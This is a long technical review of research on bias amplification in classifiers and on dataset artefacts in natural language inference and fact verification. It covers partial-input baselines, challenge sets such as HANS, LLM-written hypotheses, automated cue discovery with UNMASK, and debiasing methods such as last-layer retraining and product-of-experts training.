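When the evidence in a text is weak, the classifier usually predicts the label that most texts in the group have, but it hardly needs to consider the group when the evidence is strong. Leino and colleagues point out that if a classifier is already as accurate as the available features allow, removing this kind of over-prediction must make it less accurate. Better features can both reduce amplification and improve accuracy. In image experiments, *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) likewise found that better-performing models generally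 amplified bias less.

Much of the bias amplification that Zhao and colleagues measured on MS-COCO depended on the threshold the model used to choose between labels. The model labelled 75.6 per cent of the pictures as showing a man, although only 71.2 per cent did. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the threshold until the two percentages matched, amplification on the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' proposed remedy, which keeps the gender ratio for each object close to its value in the training data, had lowered it only to 0.021.

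### Weak features and scarce data

Some amplification is a defect of training that developers can remove without losing accuracy. Leino and colleagues generated artificial data with two equally common classes. Each class had one feature that predicted it well, and many weak features all pointed slightly towards the same class. An ideal classifier would predict the two classes equally often. Leino and colleagues trained logistic regressions on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples by gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method of adjusting parameters. These models predicted the class favoured by the weak features too often. The excess grew with the number of weak features and shrank with more training data.

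When training data was scarce, gradient descent gave weak features too much weight. One slightly excessive weight does little harm, but hundreds that favour the same class can outweigh a strong feature that favours the other. Leino and colleagues therefore tried removing the features that had the least influence on a trained model. On a prostate cancer dataset in which 51 per cent of cases belonged to the larger class, a logistic regression had over-predicted that class by 47 percentage points and was only 53 per cent accurate. After the removal, the over-prediction fell to 10 points and accuracy rose to 90 per cent.

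The effect was much smaller in Leino and colleagues' one text dataset, which consists of newsgroup posts about PCs and Macs. The excess was 1.6 points before the removal and 1.4 after it, while accuracy fell from 89 to 88 per cent. These figures also measure over-prediction of a class, not differences between demographic groups. The same mechanism could affect groups if a biography contains many faint signs of gender, such as schools, hobbies and turns of phrase, and most of them point towards the same occupation, but Leino and colleagues did not test this.

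### Model size, confidence and how easily a group is recognised

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues ran the most thorough experiments on the causes of amplification in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022). They took standard sets of small pictures of things such as clothes and animals, and randomly divided the kinds of object into a positive and a negative class. They created two artificial groups by inverting the colours of some pictures. They could set the link between group and class to any strength by choosing how much of each class to invert, for example 20 per cent of the positive pictures and 80 per cent of the negative ones. They measured directional amplification and repeated most experiments with 20 different divisions into classes.

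Models amplified the link between groups and classes when it was of intermediate strength. They showed no amplification when the groups were unrelated to the classes, and none on the clothing pictures when the group completely determined the class, because the link could not become any stronger.

Models of moderate capacity amplified bias less than smaller or larger ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small model has to rely on whatever is easiest to detect, which here was the inversion. A large model can recognise both the object and the inversion, and use the inversion to make its predictions more confident, which lowers its training loss. They varied capacity partly through weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The penalty that minimised amplification was nearly three times as strong as the one that gave the best accuracy, so tuning a model for accuracy alone may leave some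 avoidable amplification.

The relation with overconfidence was weaker. A model is overconfident if, for example, it is right less than 90 per cent of the time when it gives a probability of 90 per cent. Amplification rose with overconfidence among the larger models, but fell as overconfidence rose among the smaller ones.

Hall and colleagues found that more data reduced amplification when training sets were moderate or large, as did Leino and colleagues. But amplification was also low when the training set was very small. Hall and colleagues think this is because models then memorise accidental details and don't learn the link between group and class. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so it isn't clear which result would apply to a text classifier trained on a few hundred examples.

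The clearest finding is that amplification depends on how easy the group is to recognise. Early in training, models did well on pictures where the group suggested the right class and badly on the others, so amplification was high. It fell as they learned to recognise the objects. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the model had to predict whether a picture was inverted and the object defined the group, early training weakened the link between group and class.

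In another experiment, Hall and colleagues blended two photographs, one showing the class and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. The models weakened the link between class and group when the group was hard to see and strengthened it when the group was much more visible than the class. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks rely too heavily on easily extracted features. By the same reasoning, a classifier should amplify gender bias more when biographies contain pronouns and the occupations are hard to tell apart. But Hall and colleagues tested only images, with two classes and two groups.

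### Evidence from text

Most controlled evidence on bias amplification comes from image or tabular data. Fewer studies measure it directly in text, and many of those examine text generated by language models rather than labels assigned by classifiers.

In a small test, Wang and Russakovsky had a version of BERT fill in missing pronouns and occupations. Its choice of pronoun for each occupation had an amplification score of 0.137 against a baseline of equal numbers of "he" and "she". The score was 0.037 (±0.031) against counts from English Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training data, and −0.125 against US employment statistics. The outputs were the same each time, so a claim that a language model amplifies bias means little without a stated baseline.

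In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared the language model OLMo 7B with its public pretraining data, Dolma. For 220 occupations, they counted gendered words in Dolma sentences that mentioned the occupation, then had the model write more than 3 million short texts about people in these jobs. Their score is the average distance from an even split between men and women. It was 0.25 in the data, equivalent to a 75 to 25 split, and 0.35 in the base model's texts, equivalent to 85 to 15.

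Choosing the likelier label cannot explain this rise, because the model picked its words at random according to their probabilities. Settings that favoured likelier words made little difference. But Thaler and colleagues counted gender differently in the two cases, discarding any of the model's texts that mentioned both genders or neither. This difference may account for part of the increase.

The score fell to 0.21 after fine-tuning on instructions, then rose to 0.25, the same as for the pretraining data, after further training on people's preferences. But the bias had changed direction, as this final version of the model over-represented women in most occupations, while the data under-represented them.

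Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a similar shift in OLMo 3, a newer model from the same family. They prompted versions from four stages of training to write stories about people in 15 occupations, without specifying gender in the prompts. The odds that the person was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after instruction tuning, and 2.77 and 3.14 times the base model's after the next two stages. These estimates are too uncertain to rank the three later stages with confidence. If the base model wrote about men and women equally often, odds 3.14 times as high would mean that 76 per cent of the people were women.

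The instruction data do not explain this. They contain only 7.7 per cent more female than male words, and the people they mention in the 15 occupations are mostly men. Part of the first increase may come from the prompts, because the base model continued a first-person description while the later versions followed an instruction. Occupational stereotypes also remained after the shift, with carpenters and mechanics still the least likely to be women. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) likewise found that speech translation models do not closely follow the gender ratio of each term in their training data.

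*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, August 2026) comes closer to classification. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on *Bias in Bios* and then repeatedly on biographies it had written. After each round, the model had to choose between two related occupations for real biographies. The researchers compared its accuracy for men and women in the same occupation and combined the differences into one score.

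When the model wrote each new biography by continuing the opening of a real one, the score for unequal error rates rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. When it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the score reached 18.8 in the second round but fell back to 13.5 by the fifth, while accuracy dropped from 80 to 72 per cent. Proskurina and colleagues call the increases bias amplification, but to show amplification as Zhao and colleagues define it, they would have to compare women's share of each predicted occupation with women's share in the training data.

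## Dataset evidence that labels can be guessed from part of the input

In natural language inference, nobody can tell whether the hypothesis "The man owns the shop" is an entailment, a contradiction or neutral without reading the premise. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis should therefore do no better than chance. If it does better, the wording of the hypotheses helps predict the labels. Researchers call a classifier that sees only part of each example a partial-input baseline.

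Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure. The experimenter chooses which part of the input to keep, deletes the rest from every training and test example, trains a new classifier from scratch on what remains, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test set. If h is the remaining part and y the label, the best accuracy that any classifier could reach is

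Σ_h p(h) max_y p(y | h).

When h carries no information about the label y, the best accuracy a classifier can expect from h alone is the share of examples with the most common label, which is what "chance" means here. Chance is 34.3 per cent on the SNLI test pairs. In a dataset where 85 per cent of the examples have the same label, a classifier has to score above 85 per cent to show that h carries information about y.

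### Inference data written by crowd workers

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, on hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0 per cent of the SNLI test pairs correctly. On MNLI, where chance is about 35 per cent, it scored 53.9 per cent on the matched test and 52.3 per cent on the mismatched test. The workers' habits therefore carried over to new genres almost unchanged. Two other simple classifiers gave similar results.

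To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues ranked them by pointwise mutual information,

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label))],

which is zero when a word and a label are independent and positive when they occur together more often than that. They added 100 to every count, which keeps rare words with accidental patterns off the top of the list.

| Label | Typical words | Probable habit of the workers |
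|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "animal", "instrument", "outdoors", "some" | Replace something specific in the premise with something general |
| Neutral | "tall", "sad", "favorite", "because" | Add a plausible detail or a reason |
| Contradiction | "nobody", "never", "sleeping", "cat" | Deny the premise or describe an incompatible scene |

"Cat" is probably on the list because so many of the photographs used to build SNLI show dogs. Most of these words are uncommon. The most frequent of the five words most typical of contradictions in SNLI appears in only 3.2 per cent of contradictions, so fastText must have combined many cues to reach 67 per cent accuracy.

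The length of the hypothesis also helps predict the label. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (words and punctuation marks) are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Workers seem to have written many entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8 per cent of entailments, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2 per cent of other pairs.

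Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test pairs into "easy" ones, which fastText had classified correctly without the premise, and "hard" ones, which it had misclassified. They retested three of the best models of the time, all trained on complete pairs. The strongest, DIIN, scored 93.4 per cent on easy SNLI pairs and 72.7 per cent on hard ones. On the matched MNLI test, it scored 87.6 per cent on easy pairs and 64.1 per cent on hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts.

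The gap is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. A model that followed the same rule as fastText would get every hard pair wrong, so DIIN must have used something else for most of them, probably the premise. Hard pairs may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to artefacts.

Deleting the easy pairs does not rid a dataset of artefacts. If someone removes every contradiction whose hypothesis contains "no", the remaining hypotheses with that word will all be neutral or entailed, which creates a new artefact.

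Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using a neural network that reads the words in order. The network beat chance on six of them.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers | 69% | 34% |
| MNLI | Crowd workers | 56% | 35% |
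| SPR | Templates about participants in an event | 87% | 65% |
| SciTail | Science questions and their answers | 67% | 60% |
| JOCI | Automatic generation | 63% | 57% |
| FN+ | Sentences with a word replaced | 61% | 57% |
| ADD-1 | Sentences with an adjective added or removed | 85% | 85% |
| SICK | Sentences rewritten by rule | 57% | 57% |
| DPR | Sentences with a pronoun replaced by a noun | 50% | 50% |
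| MPE | Simplified photograph captions | 42% | 42% |

The two datasets with hypotheses written by crowd workers show the largest gains relative to chance, but datasets built in other ways also contain cues. In FN+, many of the false hypotheses are ungrammatical because the replacement word does not fit, as in "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked by hand samples of the hypotheses that the network labelled correctly, and found that 88 per cent of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20 per cent of the non-entailed ones.

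On SPR, the network scored 87 per cent from the hypothesis alone, higher than the best published score for a model that read both sentences, 81 per cent. This result has a more benign explanation, because many SPR hypotheses, such as "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient", can be judged without a premise. A network can get these right by learning something true, that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues still think such examples make a poor test of inference.

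### Learning who wrote the example

Habits also differ between workers, and a classifier can learn those differences. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied MNLI and two multiple-choice question datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Few people wrote each dataset. MNLI's 402,517 examples came from 380 people, and OpenBookQA's 5,457 came from 84, one of whom wrote nearly a quarter of them.

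When Geva and colleagues added the writer's identity to each input, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4 per cent on OpenBookQA and from 82.9 to 84.5 per cent on MNLI. Accuracy also rose from 53.6 to 55.3 per cent on CommonsenseQA, but that gain could be due to chance. BERT could also learn to identify the most prolific writers from their text alone, fairly reliably in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but poorly in MNLI.

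A random split puts examples by the same writers in both the training and test sets. Geva and colleagues instead held out all the examples by five of the less prolific writers at a time. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for each of the five groups they tried was between 12 and 23 percentage points lower than on random splits of the same size. Results on the other two datasets were mixed, and the largest drop on MNLI was under 5 points.

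Some people may write harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out one prolific writer at a time, then moved up to 30 per cent of that person's examples into the training set. Accuracy on the rest rose quickly by 10 to 20 points in the two question datasets, so those questions were not inherently hard, but it hardly changed in MNLI. Holding out writers is therefore a useful precaution for small datasets with few contributors, but it cannot reveal habits that writers share.

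### Hypotheses written by language models

Researchers now often use language models in place of crowd workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B the original SNLI instructions and had each model write hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training premises. The researchers agreed with 94 per cent of the labels in a sample from GPT-4 and 93 per cent in a sample from SNLI, but only 84 per cent for Mistral. They then fine-tuned BERT on the hypotheses from each source and tested each resulting model on the hypotheses from every source. Chance accuracy is about 33 per cent in every test.

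| Writer of the training hypotheses | Tested on crowd workers | Tested on Llama-2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama-2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

The language models' hypotheses contained stronger cues to the label than the crowd workers' did. A BERT classifier trained on the workers' hypotheses guessed labels more accurately for GPT-4's hypotheses than for the workers' own, so GPT-4 probably uses some of the same strategies more consistently. Its hypotheses share few words with the SNLI hypotheses for the same premises and labels, so it did not simply copy them. Classifiers trained on the language models' text did worse on the workers' hypotheses, which suggests that the models' text also has patterns that the workers' hypotheses lack.

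GPT-4's contradictions are especially repetitive, with the phrase "swimming in a pool" appearing in more than 10,000 of them, over a fifth of the total. In Proebsting and Poliak (2025), *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, a simple classifier limited to ten selected words exceeded 60 per cent accuracy on each language model's hypotheses, but barely beat chance on the crowd workers'. Some of the words that gave away the label came from the prompt. Llama-2's neutral hypotheses, for instance, tend to include "someone" and "catch", which both appear in the prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis.

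Proebsting and Poliak used models from 2023 and deliberately left their output unfiltered. Better prompts and filtering might remove the most obvious repetition, but the GPT-4 data show that checking the labels for correctness is not enough. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) likewise found that a language model could write mostly valid versions of two reading tests, but that other models scored higher on these than on the originals.

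### "Not enough information" in fact verification

In fact verification, a classifier decides whether the given evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Dataset builders often have to construct the examples of insufficient evidence. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) compares several ways of doing this using SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. One version uses a placeholder that marks the evidence as missing, and another uses an unrelated passage. Two harder versions use passages that share many words with the claim, or come from a document cited for it, but do not settle whether it is true.

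Qiu and colleagues measured performance on the "not enough information" label by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, had a perfect F1 of 1 when they trained and tested it on placeholders. Its F1 was 0 on both of the harder versions because it never used the label. RoBERTa and SciBERT gave the same results, in five training runs each.

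Qiu and colleagues chose the placeholder as an extreme case, but unrelated passages, a more realistic choice, also prepared the model poorly. Of 54 hard examples confirmed by human annotators, DeBERTa recognised 22 per cent as insufficient after training on unrelated passages, and none after training on placeholders. It mostly answered that the evidence supported the claim. Training on a mixture of five kinds of insufficient evidence raised the share recognised to 92 per cent. With so few test examples, only large differences like these are meaningful.

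Qiu and colleagues also prompted a larger language model, Qwen2.5-7B, without fine-tuning it. It recognised 96 per cent of the same 54 examples, partly because it applied the label too often. It recognised 1 per cent after fine-tuning on placeholders and 86 per cent after fine-tuning on the mixture, when it no longer overused the label. A model that can handle hard cases may therefore stop doing so when an easier rule fits its training data.

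### Whether models that see the whole input use the cues

A partial-input baseline is a different model from the one being examined. The baseline can use only the cues in the part of the input it is given, whereas a model trained on the whole input may use those cues, the rest of the input, or both.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI with RoBERTa. The model scored 70 per cent when trained on hypotheses alone and 91 per cent when trained on both sentences. They selected 300 pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, then rewrote each premise, but not the hypothesis, so that the correct label changed. For example, they replaced a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field with one about a girl riding an ox through the Sahara, which changed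 the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" from a contradiction to an entailment.

A model that ignored the premise would have kept its original answer. The RoBERTa trained on both sentences got about 73 per cent of the rewritten pairs right, so it used the premise. However, its accuracy ranged from 90 per cent when a contradiction became an entailment to 42 per cent when a neutral pair became one. The paper's title is therefore too strong. According to its own text, the model overcame the artefacts in many cases but not all.

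*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) automates a similar test by replacing each premise with one from another example chosen at random. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, which makes the correct label neutral, so a model that uses the premise should drop any other label it gave the original pair. Models fine-tuned on MNLI did so in only 47 to 82 per cent of cases. On the small inference dataset RTE, where partial-input baselines were much closer to chance, models did so in at least 97 per cent of cases.

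But it was also at least 97 per cent on SQuAD2.0, a reading dataset with very strong partial-input baselines. A high baseline score therefore did not predict whether models would ignore part of the input. The test can also miss other shortcuts. A model that predicts entailment whenever two sentences share many words will pass, because random sentences rarely share many words.

Elazar and colleagues excluded SNLI because its captions are so alike that a random premise often contradicts the hypothesis. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) tested RoBERTa on SNLI with uninformative premises. Its accuracy was 23.3 points higher on easy hypotheses than on hard ones, where it scored below chance. Together with Srikanth and Rudinger's result, this suggests that a model can use the premise when it is informative and still rely on cues in the hypothesis when it is not.

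Whether a model uses a cue can also depend on whether it was trained on the dataset. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined a benchmark of logs from AI agents (language models that carry out tasks in many steps). The benchmark's builders had inserted an error at one step of each run, and the task is to find that step. In one set of 311 runs, a simple classifier that scored each step's text separately found every error, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole log, found 58.8 per cent. In 310 of the runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped straight after the faulty step, which is an even simpler cue.

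When Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning for the later steps, GPT-4.1 lost 4 points of accuracy and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. Four models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels, which had scored at least 99.7 per cent, lost between 31 and 99 points. The simple classifier, which cannot detect where the reasoning stops, lost 9 points, so the added text itself can explain only a small part of the larger drops.

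When the baseline is a large language model, a high score may not indicate an artefact. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 81.0 per cent of 63 real-world claims correctly without any evidence, and 87.3 per cent with the right evidence. The researchers had prompted the model without showing it the correct labels, so it probably relied on general knowledge or memorised fact-checks.

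### Why a low score does not clear a dataset

Some cues are visible only in the complete input. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding one code word to each premise in SNLI and another to each hypothesis. When the premise contained A, for example, B in the hypothesis meant entailment, D meant neutral and F meant contradiction. Every code word appeared equally often with all three labels, so neither code word predicted the label by itself, but the two together always determined it.

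Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real SNLI data. BERT scored 70.1 per cent from the hypothesis alone and 74.6 per cent when it could also see the last noun of the premise, so it solved about 15 per cent of the pairs that had been too hard without the noun. Given "camera" and "The young boy is crying", it correctly predicted a contradiction, apparently because children in front of cameras are usually smiling. Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because the noun seems useless to a human reader. The noun could also be seen as weak but genuine evidence from the premise.

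SICK is one of the datasets on which Poliak and colleagues found that a classifier given only one sentence did no better than chance. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that word overlap between the two sentences in each SICK example strongly predicts the label, but this classifier cannot measure overlap. The unrelated passages in Qiu and colleagues' experiment may escape detection in the same way, since the cue is a mismatch between the claim and the evidence.

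Dataset builders still treat a low hypothesis-only score as proof that a dataset has no artefacts. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) says its dataset has no hypothesis-only artefacts because accuracy fell sharply without the premise. But the researchers had trained their classifiers on a different dataset, so the test could detect only artefacts that the two datasets share. A fall in accuracy is also the wrong comparison, because a model that sees only the hypothesis can do much worse than one that also sees the premise and still be far above chance, as on SNLI.

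*SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only F1 scores of 21 to 29 per cent and treats them as a sign of robustness because they fall below the 33.3 per cent expected from random guessing. However, a model that always gives the same one of three equally common labels is right a third of the time, but its F1 averaged over the labels is only 17 per cent. If the reported scores are averages of this kind, a model that mostly answers "neutral" when it has no premise could produce them whether or not the hypotheses contain cues.

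## Tests that alter the input to see whether a model uses a cue

Partial-input baselines can reveal cues in a dataset, but researchers have to alter a model's input to find out whether it uses them. They can write a challenge set, new examples in which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. They can also make counterfactual edits, which remove the cue from existing examples without changing the correct label.

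### Three shortcuts in natural language inference

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced HANS, the best-known challenge set, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They suspected that models trained on MNLI judge entailment largely by whether the hypothesis repeats words from the premise, and tested three versions of this shortcut. The last two columns show BERT's accuracy when the correct answer was entailment and when it was not.

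| Shortcut | What the model assumes | Pair on which it fails | Entailment | Not entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
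| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

The lexical overlap shortcut is usually right on MNLI, and only 261 training pairs contradict it. In 133 of those, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label those 133 pairs correctly by learning that a missing negation means contradiction, and still use lexical overlap everywhere else.

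HANS consists of 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates, and the shortcuts give the right answer for half of the pairs. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model could not succeed by rejecting unlikely events. They counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailment", so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

BERT scored 84 per cent on MNLI, so its results on HANS can't come from a general inability to do the task. If it had simply found the sentences confusing, it would have made mistakes both when the answer was entailment and when it wasn't. Crowd workers who tried a sample of HANS found it hard, averaging 76 per cent, but they did about equally well in both cases. Three linguists averaged 97 per cent.

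BERT did not always follow the shortcuts. It correctly classified about half of the cases where a clause introduced by "if" or "unless" does not have to be true, but none of those where the main clause does not have to be true. It also misclassified every pair that swapped subject and object. These figures come from a single training run, and accuracy on subject-object swaps varies widely between runs.

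McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to the MNLI training data. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to almost 100 per cent, but it may partly have learned the templates. When the researchers left some templates out of the extra training data, BERT did well on some of the missing templates and failed on others. On a separate set of sentences comparing people or animals, where the shortcut also fails, the extra data raised BERT's accuracy from 28 to 73 per cent for short sentences but only from 26 to 33 per cent for long ones. A high score on a challenge set is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped using a shortcut if it has trained on similar examples.

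### Editing existing examples

HANS sentences differ from MNLI sentences in vocabulary, length and structure, as well as in how the shortcut relates to the label. Editing an existing example keeps more of these constant.

Suppose the premise is "A man is repairing a bicycle outside a shop" and the hypothesis is "Nobody is outside the shop". Changing the hypothesis to "The street outside the shop is empty" removes the negation word, but the hypothesis still contradicts the premise. If the probability the model assigns to contradiction falls sharply, it was probably relying on "nobody". Researchers use the same kind of edit to find factors that change a language model's decision but don't appear in its written reasoning.

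An edit can also keep the cue and change the correct label. If the premise becomes "The pavement outside the shop is deserted", the original hypothesis becomes an entailment, but a model that relies on "nobody" will still predict a contradiction. A contrast set is a group of small edits to a test example, most of which change its label in this way. Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises were a test of this kind. Both kinds of edit take time to write by hand, and someone must first suspect that the model uses the cue.

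### Finding and testing cues automatically

UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, automates the search for cues as well as the edits. For MNLI, they showed GPT-4o 5,000 training pairs without labels, in batches of 40, and asked for surface patterns that are not needed for the task. They asked it to write each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any pair. For example, one rule is true when the number of shared words is more than half the length of the shorter sentence. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the code matched its description. Removing faulty and duplicate rules cut the list from 625 to 172.

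Because the rules are code, a computer can count how often each one is true for each label. Ravuru and Srivastava applied Fisher's exact test to two-by-two tables of these counts. The test calculates how likely a table at least this lopsided would be if the rule and the label were unrelated. With 172 rules and three labels, some associations would look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. They also required each association to reappear in a separate 30 per cent of the data, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. From the rules that passed, they selected ten that were strongly associated with a label, common, or both.

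Ravuru and Srivastava first tested the trained models on pairs where a cue was present but its usual label was wrong. BERT and RoBERTa both predicted that label too often for all ten cues. Something else in those pairs could have caused the errors, so they had GPT-4o edit pairs to remove the cue. They used the rule's code to confirm that the cue was gone, and had Qwen3-32B label each edited pair without being given the intended label. If an edit failed either check, they had GPT-4o redo it.

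One pair is about temples in Nepal. The premise states that both Hindu and Buddhist temples may be pagodas, while the hypothesis contradicts this and adds that "no one knows" how to build them. In the edited version, the temples "cannot" be pagodas because the style is "unknown". The pair is still a contradiction, but the edit removed four of the ten cues.

For each edited pair j, the researchers calculated

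Δpⱼ = p(y | edited pair) − p(y | original pair),

where y is the label associated with the cue. They averaged these changes over all the pairs for a cue and used a paired t-test, which compares the average with zero:

t = (mean of Δpⱼ) / (s/√n).

Here n is the number of pairs and s is the standard deviation of the changes. Because the test compares inputs within each pair, it does not matter that some pairs are harder than others. A cue counted as used if removing it lowered the probability by more than 3 percentage points on average and the p-value was below 0.01.

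| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Fall in BERT's probability (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 13.2 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Both |
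| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 8.6 | Both |
| Any of 21 negations in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
| "All", "never" or similar in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 | BERT |
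| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

By this test, BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six. The strength of a cue's correlation poorly predicted its effect on the models. The three overlap cues had some of the lowest odds ratios but the largest effects on BERT, while neither model passed the threshold for the cue with the highest odds ratio, 10.01.

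That last result is weak evidence that the models ignore the cue. Only 27 edited pairs were available, and BERT's average fall of 7.4 points was larger than its average fall for two of the cues it did use. With so few pairs, a real effect of that size would reach significance only about a third of the time.

Some of the edits also changed the correct label. A human reviewer checked 100 edits and found that the original label still held for 49 of 50 toxicity examples but only 45 of 50 MNLI pairs. In some failures, GPT-4o had softened the meaning, for instance by changing "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten makes the original label wrong, even a model that classifies every pair correctly could lower its average probability for that label by up to 10 points, more than several of the effects in the table. However, faulty edits are unlikely to explain the drop in BERT's probability when GPT-4o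 removed the combination of "there", "is", "was" or "are" with "no" or "none", because RoBERTa's predictions hardly changed on the same edits.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested BERT on two sets of film reviews. The statistical step found ten cues in each, including words such as "superb" and "stupid". Thirteen of the twenty cues occurred in enough reviews to test, and the test did not show BERT using any of them. The edits changed the probability by less than 1 point on average. BERT may still respond to "superb", because the edits had to express the same sentiment in other words, which BERT evidently recognised. Sentiment words are also part of what the task measures, as Eisenstein argued about "amazing". The experiment covered only one training run.

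On CivilComments, BERT and RoBERTa used all ten cues that UNMASK found. Six of these cues contain identity terms, such as names of religions or races. The cue with the largest effect consists of insults such as "idiot", and removing them lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points. Insults are good evidence of toxicity, so not every cue that UNMASK confirms is a shortcut.

UNMASK can find only cues that can be written as a line of code, so it misses shortcuts based on topic or writing style. The edits also remove cues that occur together, as in the temple example, so the measured drop is an upper limit on the effect of any one of them. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the test on CivilComments, removing one cue at a time, and all ten cues except interjections still had a significant effect on BERT.

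### Training models not to use a cue

Another intervention is debiasing, or training a model to rely less on a cue. If debiasing improves accuracy on examples where the cue is misleading, the cue probably caused some of the original model's errors on those examples.

The usual measure is worst-group accuracy. Researchers divide the test examples by group and label, calculate the accuracy for each combination, and report the lowest. CivilComments has 16 combinations, from eight identities and two labels. BERT's overall accuracy on this dataset was 92.6 per cent, but its worst-group accuracy was 58.97 per cent. Its worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians, so the main failure was missing abuse rather than wrongly flagging harmless comments.

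Last-layer retraining is a debiasing method that retrains only the last layer of a classifier, which converts the model's internal representation of a text into a score for each label. Developers retrain it on a balanced sample, in which each label is as common in texts with the cue as in texts without it. The cue alone no longer helps to predict the label, so the layer has to give more weight to other information in the representation. The method can work only if the representation already contains that information.

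Balancing normally requires people to label each example's group, but Ravuru and Srivastava used UNMASK's rules instead. Last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 58.97 to 71.84 per cent for BERT and from 55.66 to 72.12 per cent for RoBERTa. The inventors of last-layer retraining had reached 70.1 per cent with hand-labelled groups. BERT's overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

Product-of-experts training instead pairs the main model with a simple one that sees only the cues. During training, the two models' probabilities are multiplied and rescaled to add up to 1:

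p(y | x) ∝ p_main(y | x) × p_cue(y | x).

Suppose the main model gives each of two labels a probability of 0.5. If the cue model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the combined probability is also 0.95. The gradient at the main model's output is then a tenth of what it would be without the cue model, so the main model learns little from this example. If the cue model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.05, the gradient is nearly twice what it would be without the cue model. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples whose labels the cue model does not predict well. Developers discard the cue model after training.

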